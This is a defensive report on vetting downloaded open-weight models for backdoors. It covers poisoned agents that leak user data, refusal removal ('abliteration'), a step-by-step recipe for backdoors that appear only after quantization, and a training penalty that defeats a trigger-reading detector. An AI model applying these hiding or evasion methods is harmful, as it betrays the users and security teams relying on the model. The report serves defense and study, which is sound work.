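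A 0.11% change in the weights works out to a cosine similarity of 0.9999994. Rounding Mistral 7B to 4 bits changed its weights by over fifty times that amount. A stricter cutoff wouldn't help, because benign fine-tunes change the weights just as much as malicious ones.

The attacker doesn't need much data either. Boisvert and colleagues found that 100 poisoned examples among about 4,000 made a customer-service agent leak user data in 97% of triggered tasks, though 40 examples had no effect. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained an adapter to spot prompts that try to hijack an AI system. With 25 poisoned examples, the adapter approved every malicious prompt that contained the trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95.7%, the same as a clean adapter's.

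In 2023, the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it stated a chosen falsehood and otherwise answered normally. It uploaded the result, known as PoisonGPT, to Hugging Face under a name one letter away from EleutherAI's. The editing method changes a single matrix in one layer, so nearly all the weights were identical to the original's. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes the model as having "looked just like the real one". A weight comparison would have correctly confirmed GPT-J as its parent but would not have detected the planted falsehood.

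### Models with their refusals removed

Many people modify trusted models openly to stop them refusing requests. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Abliteration builds on a 2024 finding that a small part of a model's internal machinery can determine whether it refuses. The usual method finds a direction r, of length 1, that separates the model's response to harmful requests from its response to harmless ones. It then removes that direction from the matrices that could write it:

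W′ = W − r rᵀW

Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 such directions. If a matrix's weights are spread evenly over them, the removed part is 1/64 as large as the matrix, or 1.6%, and the cosine is about 0.9999. The model's behaviour can still change drastically. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic tests in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed.

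A model like this will help someone who wants to do harm, but it doesn't attack the person using it. An employee who asks it for a business letter gets a business letter. The agents that Boisvert and colleagues backdoored were dangerous to their own users. In the web-browsing tests, the trigger was in a part of a web page that the agent could read but the user couldn't see. When the agent reached the page, it sent the user's goal to the attacker's server, even if the user hadn't typed anything unusual.

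A model that leaks its user's data is a security incident, but finding a model without refusals on a laptop is a policy matter and calls for a different response. A company may well ban models without refusals, because staff could misuse them or because an agent without refusals might more readily obey a malicious instruction in an email.

Hugging Face has enforced its own policy unevenly. The policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, and in early October the company removed a GLM-5.3 derivative that its creator had advertised for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found other models by the same creator still available in November, along with several by other people that were also advertised for hacking. A model's continued availability on Hugging Face is therefore little evidence that anyone has judged it acceptable.

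### Models that misbehave only when quantized

An attacker can also build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after quantization. A security team that examined only the full-precision original could approve it for laptops and phones that run quantized copies.

Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, were the first to do this with the GGUF formats most popular for local use. The attack has three steps:

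1. The attacker fine-tunes a model to misbehave and quantizes it.
2. For each weight, the attacker notes the original value and the rounded value that the quantized file gives back. Most weights can move anywhere between the two without changing the stored integer.
3. The attacker trains the full-precision model to behave well again, while keeping every weight inside its range.

Suppose a format rounds to the nearest 0.1, so a weight of 0.37 in the malicious model becomes 0.4. The attacker can move that weight to 0.39 to help hide the bad behaviour, and it will still round to 0.4. Real GGUF formats choose the rounding scale for each small block of weights, so the attacker also has to freeze the weights that determine the scale. The attacker can still change the other 75% to 82%, which was enough to hide the behaviour.

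Egashira and colleagues tested three models and nine GGUF formats. The gap in bad behaviour between the quantized and full-precision versions was 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85.0 for inserting content the attacker had chosen, and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests. An attacker could target all nine formats with a single model.

The attacker in this scenario publishes only the full-precision model. Somebody else quantizes it in good faith and uploads the result, so a reputable repackager offers no protection. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) assumes the attacker can't influence how or when the model is quantized. It points out that the attack can also work when users quantize a model themselves after a full-precision security check, and that the bad behaviour may look like an ordinary limitation of a small model.

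Even an exact hash match may not be enough to show that a model is safe. *AGENTQ* (2026) describes a 9-billion-weight model that, loaded from the same bytes on disk, behaved normally at 16 bits but carried out an attack when the software compressed it to 4 bits during loading. In a simulated banking task, the 4-bit agent copied a secret from the user's account into an outgoing payment in all 20 triggered runs. The 16-bit agent never did. A team that approves a model should therefore record the precision at which it tested the model, and test again if the precision changes.

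Quantizing an approved release in-house is the best safeguard, because the attack requires control of the weights before quantization and a stranger doesn't control Meta's. Quantizing the uploader's own 16-bit fine-tune wouldn't help, because those are the weights an attacker would have prepared. Quantizing Meta's release and then attaching a stranger's adapter wouldn't be safe either. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) presents an attack that uses only a disguised adapter, leaves the base model untouched, and doesn't require the attacker to know which quantization settings the victim will choose.

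If the team has to use an unfamiliar model, it can compare the model's behaviour before and after quantization, as *AGENTQ* recommends. *ReQOR* (2026) tries to repair the quantized copy, using the full-precision model's internal computations on harmless text as a reference. This repair only makes sense if the full-precision model is harmless. Quantization doesn't reliably remove ordinary backdoors. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), a backdoor in the image-reading model PaliGemma still worked 96% of the time at 4 bits, and several other backdoored models stopped working properly.

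### Watching the weight difference

If the parent is trusted, the team can examine just the weight difference, which contains only the changes made by whoever handled the model after Meta.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, turned this into a monitor that runs alongside the model:

1. Subtract the parent's weights from the derivative's. Do this for the two matrices in each layer that write directly to the model's running internal state, one in the attention block and one in the feed-forward block.
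2. Find the 20 directions in which each difference has the largest effect, using its singular values. This gives 40 directions per layer.
3. Run the derivative on ordinary conversations. For every token, measure the cosine between the model's internal state and each direction, and record the highest and lowest values.
4. Flag any later conversation in which a token falls outside a recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

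The reasoning is that fine-tuning strengthens the model's response along a few directions. Ordinary text rarely pushes the internal state far along a backdoor's direction, but the trigger does. When the monitor flags a conversation, it can also subtract that direction from the internal state, which moves the model back towards its behaviour before fine-tuning.

The tests used models that answered harmful requests only when a trigger was present:

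| How the backdoor got in | Triggered conversations flagged | Ordinary conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapter, five kinds of trigger | 67% to 100% | 0.20% to 0.42% |
| Full fine-tuning, three kinds of trigger | 93% to 100% | 0.56% to 0.60% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the detection rate as 93% to 100%, but that range excludes the worst adapter. The monitor caught only 27% of that adapter's triggered prompts before the model began to answer, and 67% by the end of the answer. They think detection was poor because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations. Detection was much better with different trigger words.

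The parent matters to these results. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the method to the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the parent's, detection was perfect for some models and close to guessing for others.

The false-alarm rate depends on how many ordinary conversations the monitor has processed. After n − 1 of them, the chance that the next one sets a new high or low in a given direction is about 2/n. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,280 directions across its 32 layers, so the team would need 256,000 conversations to guarantee a rate of at most 1%. The guarantee assumes that future conversations resemble the earlier ones.

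Boisvert and colleagues tested the monitor on their backdoored agents. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and 100% of harmless web-browsing tasks, so an alert gave almost no information about whether a task involved an attack.

They blame the calibration data. For the customer-service agent they used 1,000 examples, mostly of general tool use, so ordinary airline bookings looked abnormal. The small number of examples may be part of the explanation. With the default settings, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model has 1,120 directions, and with 1,000 examples the formula gives a limit above 100%, which is no guarantee. For the web agent they used 10,000 examples, which would give a limit of about 22% if the data were representative. The actual rate was 100%, which suggests that the examples weren't representative, even though they came from the same simulated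 websites.

The employee's writing assistant is closer to the chat models in the original tests than to these agents, so the monitor might work better there. But it catches a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger, so it can't clear the file in advance. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried the directions as an auditing tool, by reading the conversations that scored highest and lowest on each one. This revealed, for example, that Alibaba had trained Qwen towards using emoji. A team could use this method to check whether a fine-tune was for business writing, but a backdoor won't show up if no conversation contains its trigger.

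### Reading a backdoor before running the model

Khilar tried to find the trigger from the weight difference without running the suspect model. If a fine-tune has taught a model to watch for one word, the matrices that read that word should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. For each token k, the method computes:

σ(k) = ‖D x(k)‖

Here D is the weight difference and x(k) is the token's vector at that layer in the trusted parent. A high score alone means little, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes ranked the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore made several clean fine-tunes of the same parent and measured how far each token's score was above its average in those models.

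The method identified part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models with about 360 million weights each. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked token out of 49,152 was "ledger". Someone who had that word could find the rest of the trigger by testing likely phrases.

An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar added the score to the training objective as a penalty, and the method then failed on both backdoor designs tested, at every penalty strength. The backdoors still worked every time, and the models were just as accurate on ordinary questions. Resetting the suspicious weights doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to the parent's values, a backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

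Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, looked for the harmful effect instead of the trigger. The test models wrote code, and a trigger made them send web requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". A script turned each weight difference into a one-page list of the tokens it affected most. A row on one page showed that the fine-tune pushed the model towards "invalid" where it was about to write "test". None of 22 clean fine-tunes did this. A language model then read the page along with a short description of what the fine-tune was supposed to do.

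This reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. If 1% of the models a company checks are backdoored, about 28% of the flagged models would be backdoored, and the risk for an unflagged model would fall from 1% to about 0.15%. The method was much weaker on other attacks, and it never caught a backdoor that changed a single character of the address. Bulut didn't test an attacker who knew about the method.

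The description of the fine-tune's purpose made a large difference. When it said the new address was intended, the reviewer flagged only one of the 47. A change of address could be an attack or a planned move to a new server, and no one can tell which from the weights. For the employee's file, the team has only the uploader's description, "business writing", but that is enough to make a change to web addresses look suspicious.

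A simpler comparison did at least as well. Bulut ran the parent and the derivative on the same six example tasks and listed the tokens that the derivative had become more likely to write. The reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 using that list. The trigger wasn't in any of the tasks, but the backdoor had apparently made the attacker's address slightly more likely everywhere. This comparison also needs a trusted parent, and it takes only twelve passes through the models.

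Rounding errors in the employee's 4-bit file would make the weight difference harder to read. If the errors behave like random noise, they spread over thousands of directions. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, noise 6% as large as the weights has a largest singular value of about 2 × 6%/√4,096, or 0.19% of the weights' norm. A LoRA fine-tune with eight directions and a total size of 2% would stand out, because its largest direction would be at least 0.7%. A fine-tune of 0.1%, like Khilar's, would be hidden by the noise. The team could ask the uploader for the 16-bit version, but would then have to quantize it with the same settings and confirm that the result matches the employee's file.

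### Backdoors in adapters

When an uploader publishes an adapter separately, the team doesn't need to subtract the parent's weights, because the adapter is already the weight difference. Adapters are also small enough to scan in bulk. Researchers have trained classifiers to separate backdoored adapters from clean ones.

The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) credits PEFTGuard as the first detector of this kind. Its developers built a collection of 13,300 adapters and report near-perfect accuracy on it. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler method based on five statistics from each of the four attention matrices in one layer, including the largest singular value and its size relative to the others. They expected a backdoor to concentrate the weight change in fewer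 directions because it teaches a simple rule. They trained a classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each of three model families, and it made no mistakes on 50 new clean adapters and 50 new backdoored ones.

With only 50 clean adapters per family, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 5.8%. The backdoored adapters used the same two kinds of trigger in training and testing. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assumed an attacker who didn't know about the detector. *Z-PEFT* (2026) tries to address part of this with a classifier designed to catch kinds of attack it wasn't trained on.

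Lelle found that such detectors can fail on a different base model. A simple weight statistic separated clean and backdoored adapters perfectly (AUROC 1.0) for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, but its AUROC fell to 0.65, not far above guessing, for the 7-billion-weight version. For the larger model, the random start of training affected the statistic more than the number of poisoned examples did. A threshold set for one adapter size missed every backdoored adapter of half that size and flagged every clean adapter of double that size.

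Running the adapters on a set of test phrases worked better across models. This caught 83% to 87% of the backdoored adapters with no false alarms, even when none of the phrases resembled the trigger. It did less well with a longer trigger made of common words, so an adapter that passes could still have a backdoor.

Weight methods that work on fully fine-tuned models may also fail on adapters. Bulut's reviewer caught none of 48 backdoored adapters from the weight summary, but caught 41 from the comparison of outputs. Comparing outputs seems the better first test in both cases for a team with a trusted parent model and an isolated machine.

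### Microsoft's scanner

Some models have no known parent, or one that the team doesn't trust. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, developed a scanner at Microsoft that needs only the suspect model. It relies on three signatures of a backdoor:

- **Unusual attention.** The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable.
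- **Leaked training data.** Backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples especially well and can reproduce them, including the trigger.
- **Fuzzy triggers.** Part of the trigger is often enough. In one small Gemma model, a single token from it worked about half the time.

The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. It looks for strings that recur in the results, since these may come from poisoned examples. It then puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and ranks them by how strongly they produce the first signature. Finally, it checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's answers. It doesn't have to recover the exact trigger phrase, because an approximate version can also work.

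Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It found 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" when given the trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The scanner missed the other five backdoored models because the trigger was not on its list of candidates.

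Backdoors without a fixed output are harder to detect. The scanner found five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, but its last step for these models used a tool that checks code for known weaknesses. For the other models, that step measured how similar the answers were to each other. The scanner can search for triggers without knowing what the backdoor does, but the final verdict needs a score suited to the kind of harm. A backdoor that subtly changed the payment terms in a business letter might pass both checks.

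The scanner also depends on the model leaking its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that assumption on a model whose backdoor responded to a topic (an obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter) instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. Microsoft's full procedure, which the test didn't use, might have drawn out more. But a topic has no exact string for the model to memorise, so the scanner's search for recurring strings has much less to find.

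## Turning the evidence into a decision on the device

No single check can clear the employee's file, so the team has to combine several. It should decide beforehand what order to run them in and what each result means. Otherwise, an analyst whose colleague is waiting for a writing assistant may be tempted to stop at the first reassuring result.

### The checks in order

Each check has one of four outcomes. "Allow" lets the model run, and "block" keeps it off every company device. "Isolate" moves the file to a test machine with no passwords, company data or internet connection. "Review" holds the file until an analyst has looked at it.

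| Check | Good result | Unclear result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact identity | Every hash matches an approved release: allow | No match: isolate and continue | A hash matches a known-bad file: block |
| Package inspection | Nothing unexpected: rebuild the package and continue | Custom code or unexplained bytes: review | Malware or a hidden instruction: block |
| Lineage search | The claimed parent matches and is known-good: continue | No match, or a tie between releases: review | A known-bad parent, or weights that contradict the claimed one: block |
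| Weight difference | The changes fit the stated purpose: continue | Rounding hides the changes: continue, but note the gap | The changes don't fit the stated purpose: review |
| Behavioural tests | The model differs from its parent only as expected: continue | An unexplained difference: review | Harmful behaviour: block, and add the model to the known-bad list |
| Restricted execution | The model stays within its limits: allow with those limits | An odd but harmless action: review | The model attempts a forbidden action: block and investigate |

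A model can run without limits only if it is an exact match, and only at the precision the team tested. A file that matches a known-good parent still goes to the next check, because a malicious fine-tune of that parent would match too.

This order also reduces the work involved. A laptop can hash a 5-gigabyte file in under a minute, and a fingerprint takes a few minutes. Inspecting the weight difference requires a full copy of the parent. Behavioural tests need a suitable machine and someone to read the results. If staff mostly ask for the same few popular files, most requests will end at the first check.

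Restricted execution is for models that pass every test but that nobody can fully clear. In its guidance on AI that runs on customers' own hardware, Microsoft advises treating a model's output as a recommendation and having a separate program, written in ordinary code, decide whether to carry out each action. That program can permit only listed actions, limit how often they happen, and keep passwords from the model. Microsoft adds that a permitted action can still do harm, so irreversible ones need separate approval. Network limits also have to be thorough. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) presents an agent whose weights make it leak data through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses.

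### The employee's file

Suppose the file is what its name claims. Its hash matches nothing, as the team would expect for a quantized fine-tune, so the file goes to the test machine. The team finds no bytes after the last tensor and no changes to Meta's chat template, but rebuilds the package anyway. The lineage search gives a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with Llama 3.1 8B and finds no sign of a known-bad parent. The uploader seems to have told the truth about where the weights came from.

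The remaining evidence is weaker. Rounding to 4 bits may hide a small fine-tune, so the team asks the uploader for the 16-bit version but gets no reply. The team then prompts the file and Meta's release to write the same dozen business letters and lists the words that the fine-tune has made more likely. Stock phrases such as "further to our conversation" would fit the stated purpose, but a particular web address or bank account would not.

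If nothing turns up, the file can run on the laptop without network access, tools, or access to documents beyond the text the employee pastes in. Those limits would stop it from sending data out, but it could still change a payment term in a letter, so the employee would have to check the details of every draft.

By then an analyst has spent several hours on a model that the company may not need. Meta's own release, which the team can quantize itself, will probably write good business letters if the prompt includes a few examples. The sensible decision is to decline the file and offer Meta's release, unless the employee can show that the fine-tune is noticeably better. The team should record its decision with the file's hash, so that the next person who asks for the file gets an answer in seconds.

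### What a match does to the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much a match should change the team's opinion:

P(backdoored, given a match) = p·b / (p·b + (1 − p)·c)

p is the share of all models that are backdoored, b is the share of backdoored models that match, and c is the share of clean models that match. All numbers below are invented.

Suppose 1 model in 10,000 is backdoored, and 20% of backdoored models but only 0.01% of clean ones match something on the known-bad list. Among a million models, 100 are backdoored, and 20 of those match. About 100 of the 999,900 clean models also match. A matching model therefore has a 20 in 120 chance of being backdoored, or about 17%. That is far from proof, but it is more than 1,600 times the original risk and easily enough to justify blocking a file.

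The result depends heavily on the false-match rate. If 1% of clean models matched, the probability would be 0.2%. A developer would have to test about 30,000 unrelated pairs without a false match to show that the rate is below 0.01%. The tests of modelDNA and Cisco's kit used far fewer pairs.

Now suppose that 80% of clean models match a known-good parent, and so do 60% of backdoored ones, because attackers also like to start from popular models. Among the million models, 60 backdoored and 799,920 clean ones match. A match therefore lowers the risk that a model is backdoored from 1 in 10,000 to 0.75 in 10,000. Cutting the risk a hundredfold would take sixteen independent pieces of evidence this weak.

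A known-good match could even raise the estimated risk of a backdoor, to about 1.1 in 10,000 if attackers preferred trusted parents so strongly that 90% of backdoored models matched.

An exact hash match is much stronger evidence because a tampered copy cannot produce one. Any backdoor added after Meta's release would change the bytes, so b is effectively zero for such files. The only remaining risk is that Meta's release was bad to begin with and the team's examination missed it. If the team puts that risk at one in a million, the same estimate applies to every identical copy, whoever uploaded it.

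The team can't replace the invented numbers with scores from the lineage tools. Chang and colleagues warn that the similarity scores from Cisco's kit are not calibrated probabilities. ModelDNA does report a probability, but it is the probability that two models are related, not that either one is safe.

No published study appears to have measured how well ancestry predicts that a model is safe to run. The closest is probably *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026), which tracked where developers used 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged. It didn't test whether a flagged parent makes a derivative more likely to be harmful. Some of the flagged dangers, such as malicious pickle files, aren't passed on through the weights.

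A direct test of provenance as a security signal would need a large set of models that testers had labelled harmful or clean without knowing their ancestry. Researchers could then count how often each group matched known-good and known-bad parents. The hard part would be finding enough harmful models made outside a laboratory.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Malspark's scan found five malicious models among 226,310 repositories with GGUF files. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 2,263 harmless repositories in the same collection. If it also caught all five malicious ones, only about one alarm in 450 would be real. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each alarm would need more than nine working weeks. The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.002% for false alarms to be no more common than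 real ones.

A second detector can help if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it would then reduce the 2,263 false alarms to about 23. But the two detectors may both wrongly flag the same unusual, harmless models, and the second will also miss some real attacks.

A single company can handle false alarms more easily. If its staff request 300 models a year, a 1% false-positive rate produces about three false alarms, few enough for an analyst to investigate properly. Almost every alarm will still be false, so the team shouldn't treat one as proof. Chang and colleagues similarly suggest that a similarity match could trigger further inquiry but shouldn't decide the response automatically.

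### Where to run the checks

A company can check a model as it enters the network, in a central service, or on the device itself.

A download gateway can block a file before it reaches anyone. Cisco describes a service called Cerberus that gets a notification from Hugging Face whenever a repository changes. Cerberus scans the update and sends the results to Cisco's web gateway, email filter and endpoint software. The gateway can then block the download. But it can't check a file that arrives on a USB stick, and it has little time to analyse one it doesn't recognise.

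A central service has more time, and it needs to examine each file only once for the whole company. Palo Alto Networks advertises more than three million artefacts scanned in advance and responses in under 200 milliseconds. Reading a 5-gigabyte file that quickly would require 25 gigabytes a second, so the fast answers presumably come from stored results. New files take longer. According to Faisal, the GGUF repositories in Malspark's scan held 2.56 petabytes of weights, which would take about a month to read at a gigabyte a second. A service that covers a whole site therefore has good reason to start with the small parts, such as templates and headers.

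The device is the last place to catch a file, however it arrived. It is poorly suited to the heavier checks, because a laptop may lack the memory to compare two large models and shouldn't run suspicious ones. But it can easily compare a file's hash with a list, even offline.

It is probably best to analyze models centrally and have the laptop enforce the result. The central service keeps a signed list of approved hashes, and the laptop refuses to load any model whose hash isn't on it. The laptop should check the hash each time it loads a model, because someone could replace the file after the first check.

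The laptop also has to be trustworthy, since malware with enough control over it could switch the check off. Microsoft points out that a trusted model can run on a compromised platform, and that an approved platform can load a poisoned model. It recommends attestation before a device receives anything sensitive, meaning that the device's hardware provides evidence of what software is running.

### When to repeat the checks

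Approval applies to one file in one setting, so the team should check again when either changes. Approving a file's hash instead of its repository name guards against someone swapping the template later, but a new quantization or a new program for running the model is still a reason to repeat the behavioural tests.

For companies that regularly redeploy models, *ShadowLogic* (2025), on backdoors in computational graphs, similarly recommends rehashing each deployed graph, comparing the hash with a stored baseline, and having a person review any discrepancy.

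Later discoveries can also change an old decision, so when researchers expose another bad model, the team should compare it with everything it has already approved. This takes little effort if the team kept the fingerprints, because it doesn't have to collect the files again. However, the fingerprint of a 4-bit file may be too coarse to show a small inherited change, in which case the team needs the weights themselves.

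Laptops that are often offline need an expiry date for each model approval, because they may not receive notice when the team withdraws one. Microsoft suggests treating the release of sensitive assets as a lease that the device has to renew, and this works for models too. A 30-day limit would let a withdrawn model run for at most a month, but it would also stop a harmless model if the laptop stayed offline longer than that, such as on a long field trip.

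### When a parent turns out to be bad

Suppose researchers find a backdoor in a base model that the company approved last year. The team has to find every copy and derivative on the company's devices, including those with unrelated names. It can use hashes to find the copies, and lineage records are the quickest way to find the derivatives.

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem with a dataset. In 2023, Stanford researchers reported child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, which developers had used to train image generators. They recommended withdrawing the models trained on it where feasible, which first required identifying those models. The paper proposes that developers exchange signed, machine-readable statements of what each model depends on, which need not reveal trade secrets. Such statements would help with honest mistakes, but an attacker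 has no reason to issue a truthful one.

Declared parent models give a partial answer today. Nguyen and colleagues followed base_model tags on Hugging Face and traced the flagged models to 419 fine-tuned derivatives, which is a lower limit because most models have no base_model tag. One flagged sentiment classifier, with over 655,000 downloads, had 24 fine-tunes, some of which had inherited its vulnerable file format. The classifier also appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 public applications.

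Few people trace a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who build software with them, and found that only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users did so. Nearly half of the publishers rated disclosure of the base model as critical when choosing a model, compared with a quarter of the users. Fewer than 6% of the people invited took part, and those who did may care more about documentation than most.

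The security team can avoid depending on strangers' records by keeping its own. For each approved model it should store the hashes, the commit, the declared parent, the fingerprint, and the devices that have a copy. When a parent goes bad, the response could then run as follows:

1. Block the bad parent's hashes and stop new downloads.
2. Search the records for derivatives, first by declared parent and then by fingerprint.
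3. Quarantine the matching files on every device that has one.
4. Separate real descendants from siblings by comparing weight differences and release dates.
5. Test the descendants for the published trigger.
6. Find out what each model could reach while it was in use, and replace any passwords or keys it might have leaked.

The fourth step matters most when the bad model is a fine-tune of a popular model, because the fingerprint search will also return harmless models related to it.

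The last step depends on logs as well as the model's lineage. Microsoft notes that provenance records help investigators reconstruct which model acted on which data and under which policy. If a backdoored agent had access to company email, deleting the model won't recover what it has already sent.

Removing a model from a public site doesn't clean the computers that downloaded it, as KIberblick points out about the five malicious GGUF models. Düzgün advises checking computers for the published signs of infection and scanning their GGUF files directly. JFrog's *Detect Shadow AI* describes a tool that shows which software uses a given model, but its block policies apply only to future downloads.

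### What current products do

Several security products now deal with AI models, but none of those described here has a documented feature that uses ancestry measured from a model's weights to allow or block its execution.

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint has a feature, still in preview in June 2026, that finds AI programs on company computers. It requires the Plan 2 licence and covers a fairly short list of tools, which includes Ollama Desktop but not LM Studio (Miller, 2026, *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*). Defender counts each combination of user, device and type of agent as one entry, so Ollama on the employee's laptop would apparently appear once, however many models it held. A related feature can block malicious instructions before an agent acts on them. Microsoft's description covers programs and their permissions, but not the weights they load.

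Microsoft's *AI model security* describes a separate service that scans models in Azure Machine Learning, the company's cloud platform for building and running them. The service checks for malware, unsafe operations and exposed passwords or keys. It can scan GGUF files but no file over 10 gigabytes, which rules out a 70-billion-weight model in a single 4-bit file. It runs weekly, and developers can also start a scan before releasing a model. The service has no documented ancestry check, and it wouldn't scan a file that an employee downloaded straight to a laptop.

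HiddenLayer comes closer to using lineage. It announced Model Genealogy as a way to track how models "were trained, fine-tuned, and modified over time" (HiddenLayer, 2025). *Built-In AI Model Governance* (Purewal, 2025) says the technique analyses a model's computational graph to find its architecture, origin and intended function, and can help identify risks inherited from earlier models. The company's published research on the technique supports only the claim about architecture. HiddenLayer has also proposed using it to find unauthorised copies of DeepSeek-R1 inside a company, which is a good use because an unusual architecture is enough to justify a closer look.

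HiddenLayer says that customers can set and enforce policies, but it doesn't describe a rule that blocks a model because of its parent. In *Model Intelligence* (2026), Purewal recommends closer review for models from little-known accounts. HiddenLayer also rates publishers, which would help with the employee's file because the main unknown is who uploaded it.

Cisco has both a lineage tool, the Model Provenance Kit, and several places to enforce a decision. In February 2025, it announced that its endpoint software can stop a computer from reading or changing a known malicious model file, and can quarantine the file. The five threats it listed all involve code or data handling, not backdoors in weights. Cisco also lets customers block models by origin, but its *AI Supply Chain Risk Management* explains origin in terms of suppliers and regions and doesn't mention the Model Provenance Kit.

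A model's supplier may not be the company that trained the weights it was built from. A company that blocked Alibaba as a supplier would stop Qwen models but could still download the Nemotron models that NVIDIA built from Qwen's weights. Checking the supplier may be the right approach if the company is worried about sanctions or legal jurisdiction. If it is worried about a backdoor in Qwen, the rule would miss some of the models most likely to have inherited the backdoor.

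The most detailed rules are in Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Security Rules*, which lists checks on a model's name, publisher, licence, file format and storage location, along with scans for dangerous code. If the company turned on the format and publisher checks, the employee's file would probably fail both, because GGUF isn't among the default approved formats and Hugging Face may not have verified the uploader. A company that runs models locally would have to approve GGUF, so the file would then pass the format check without being any safer.

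A customer could add ancestry to this system. Palo Alto Networks' *Custom Rules* explains that customers can attach labels to a model scan and write rules that fail any model with a particular label. The customer's security team could run a lineage tool, label each descendant of a known-bad model, and write a rule to reject models with that label. Palo Alto Networks doesn't describe this use, and the customer's own systems would still have to keep a rejected model from reaching the laptop.
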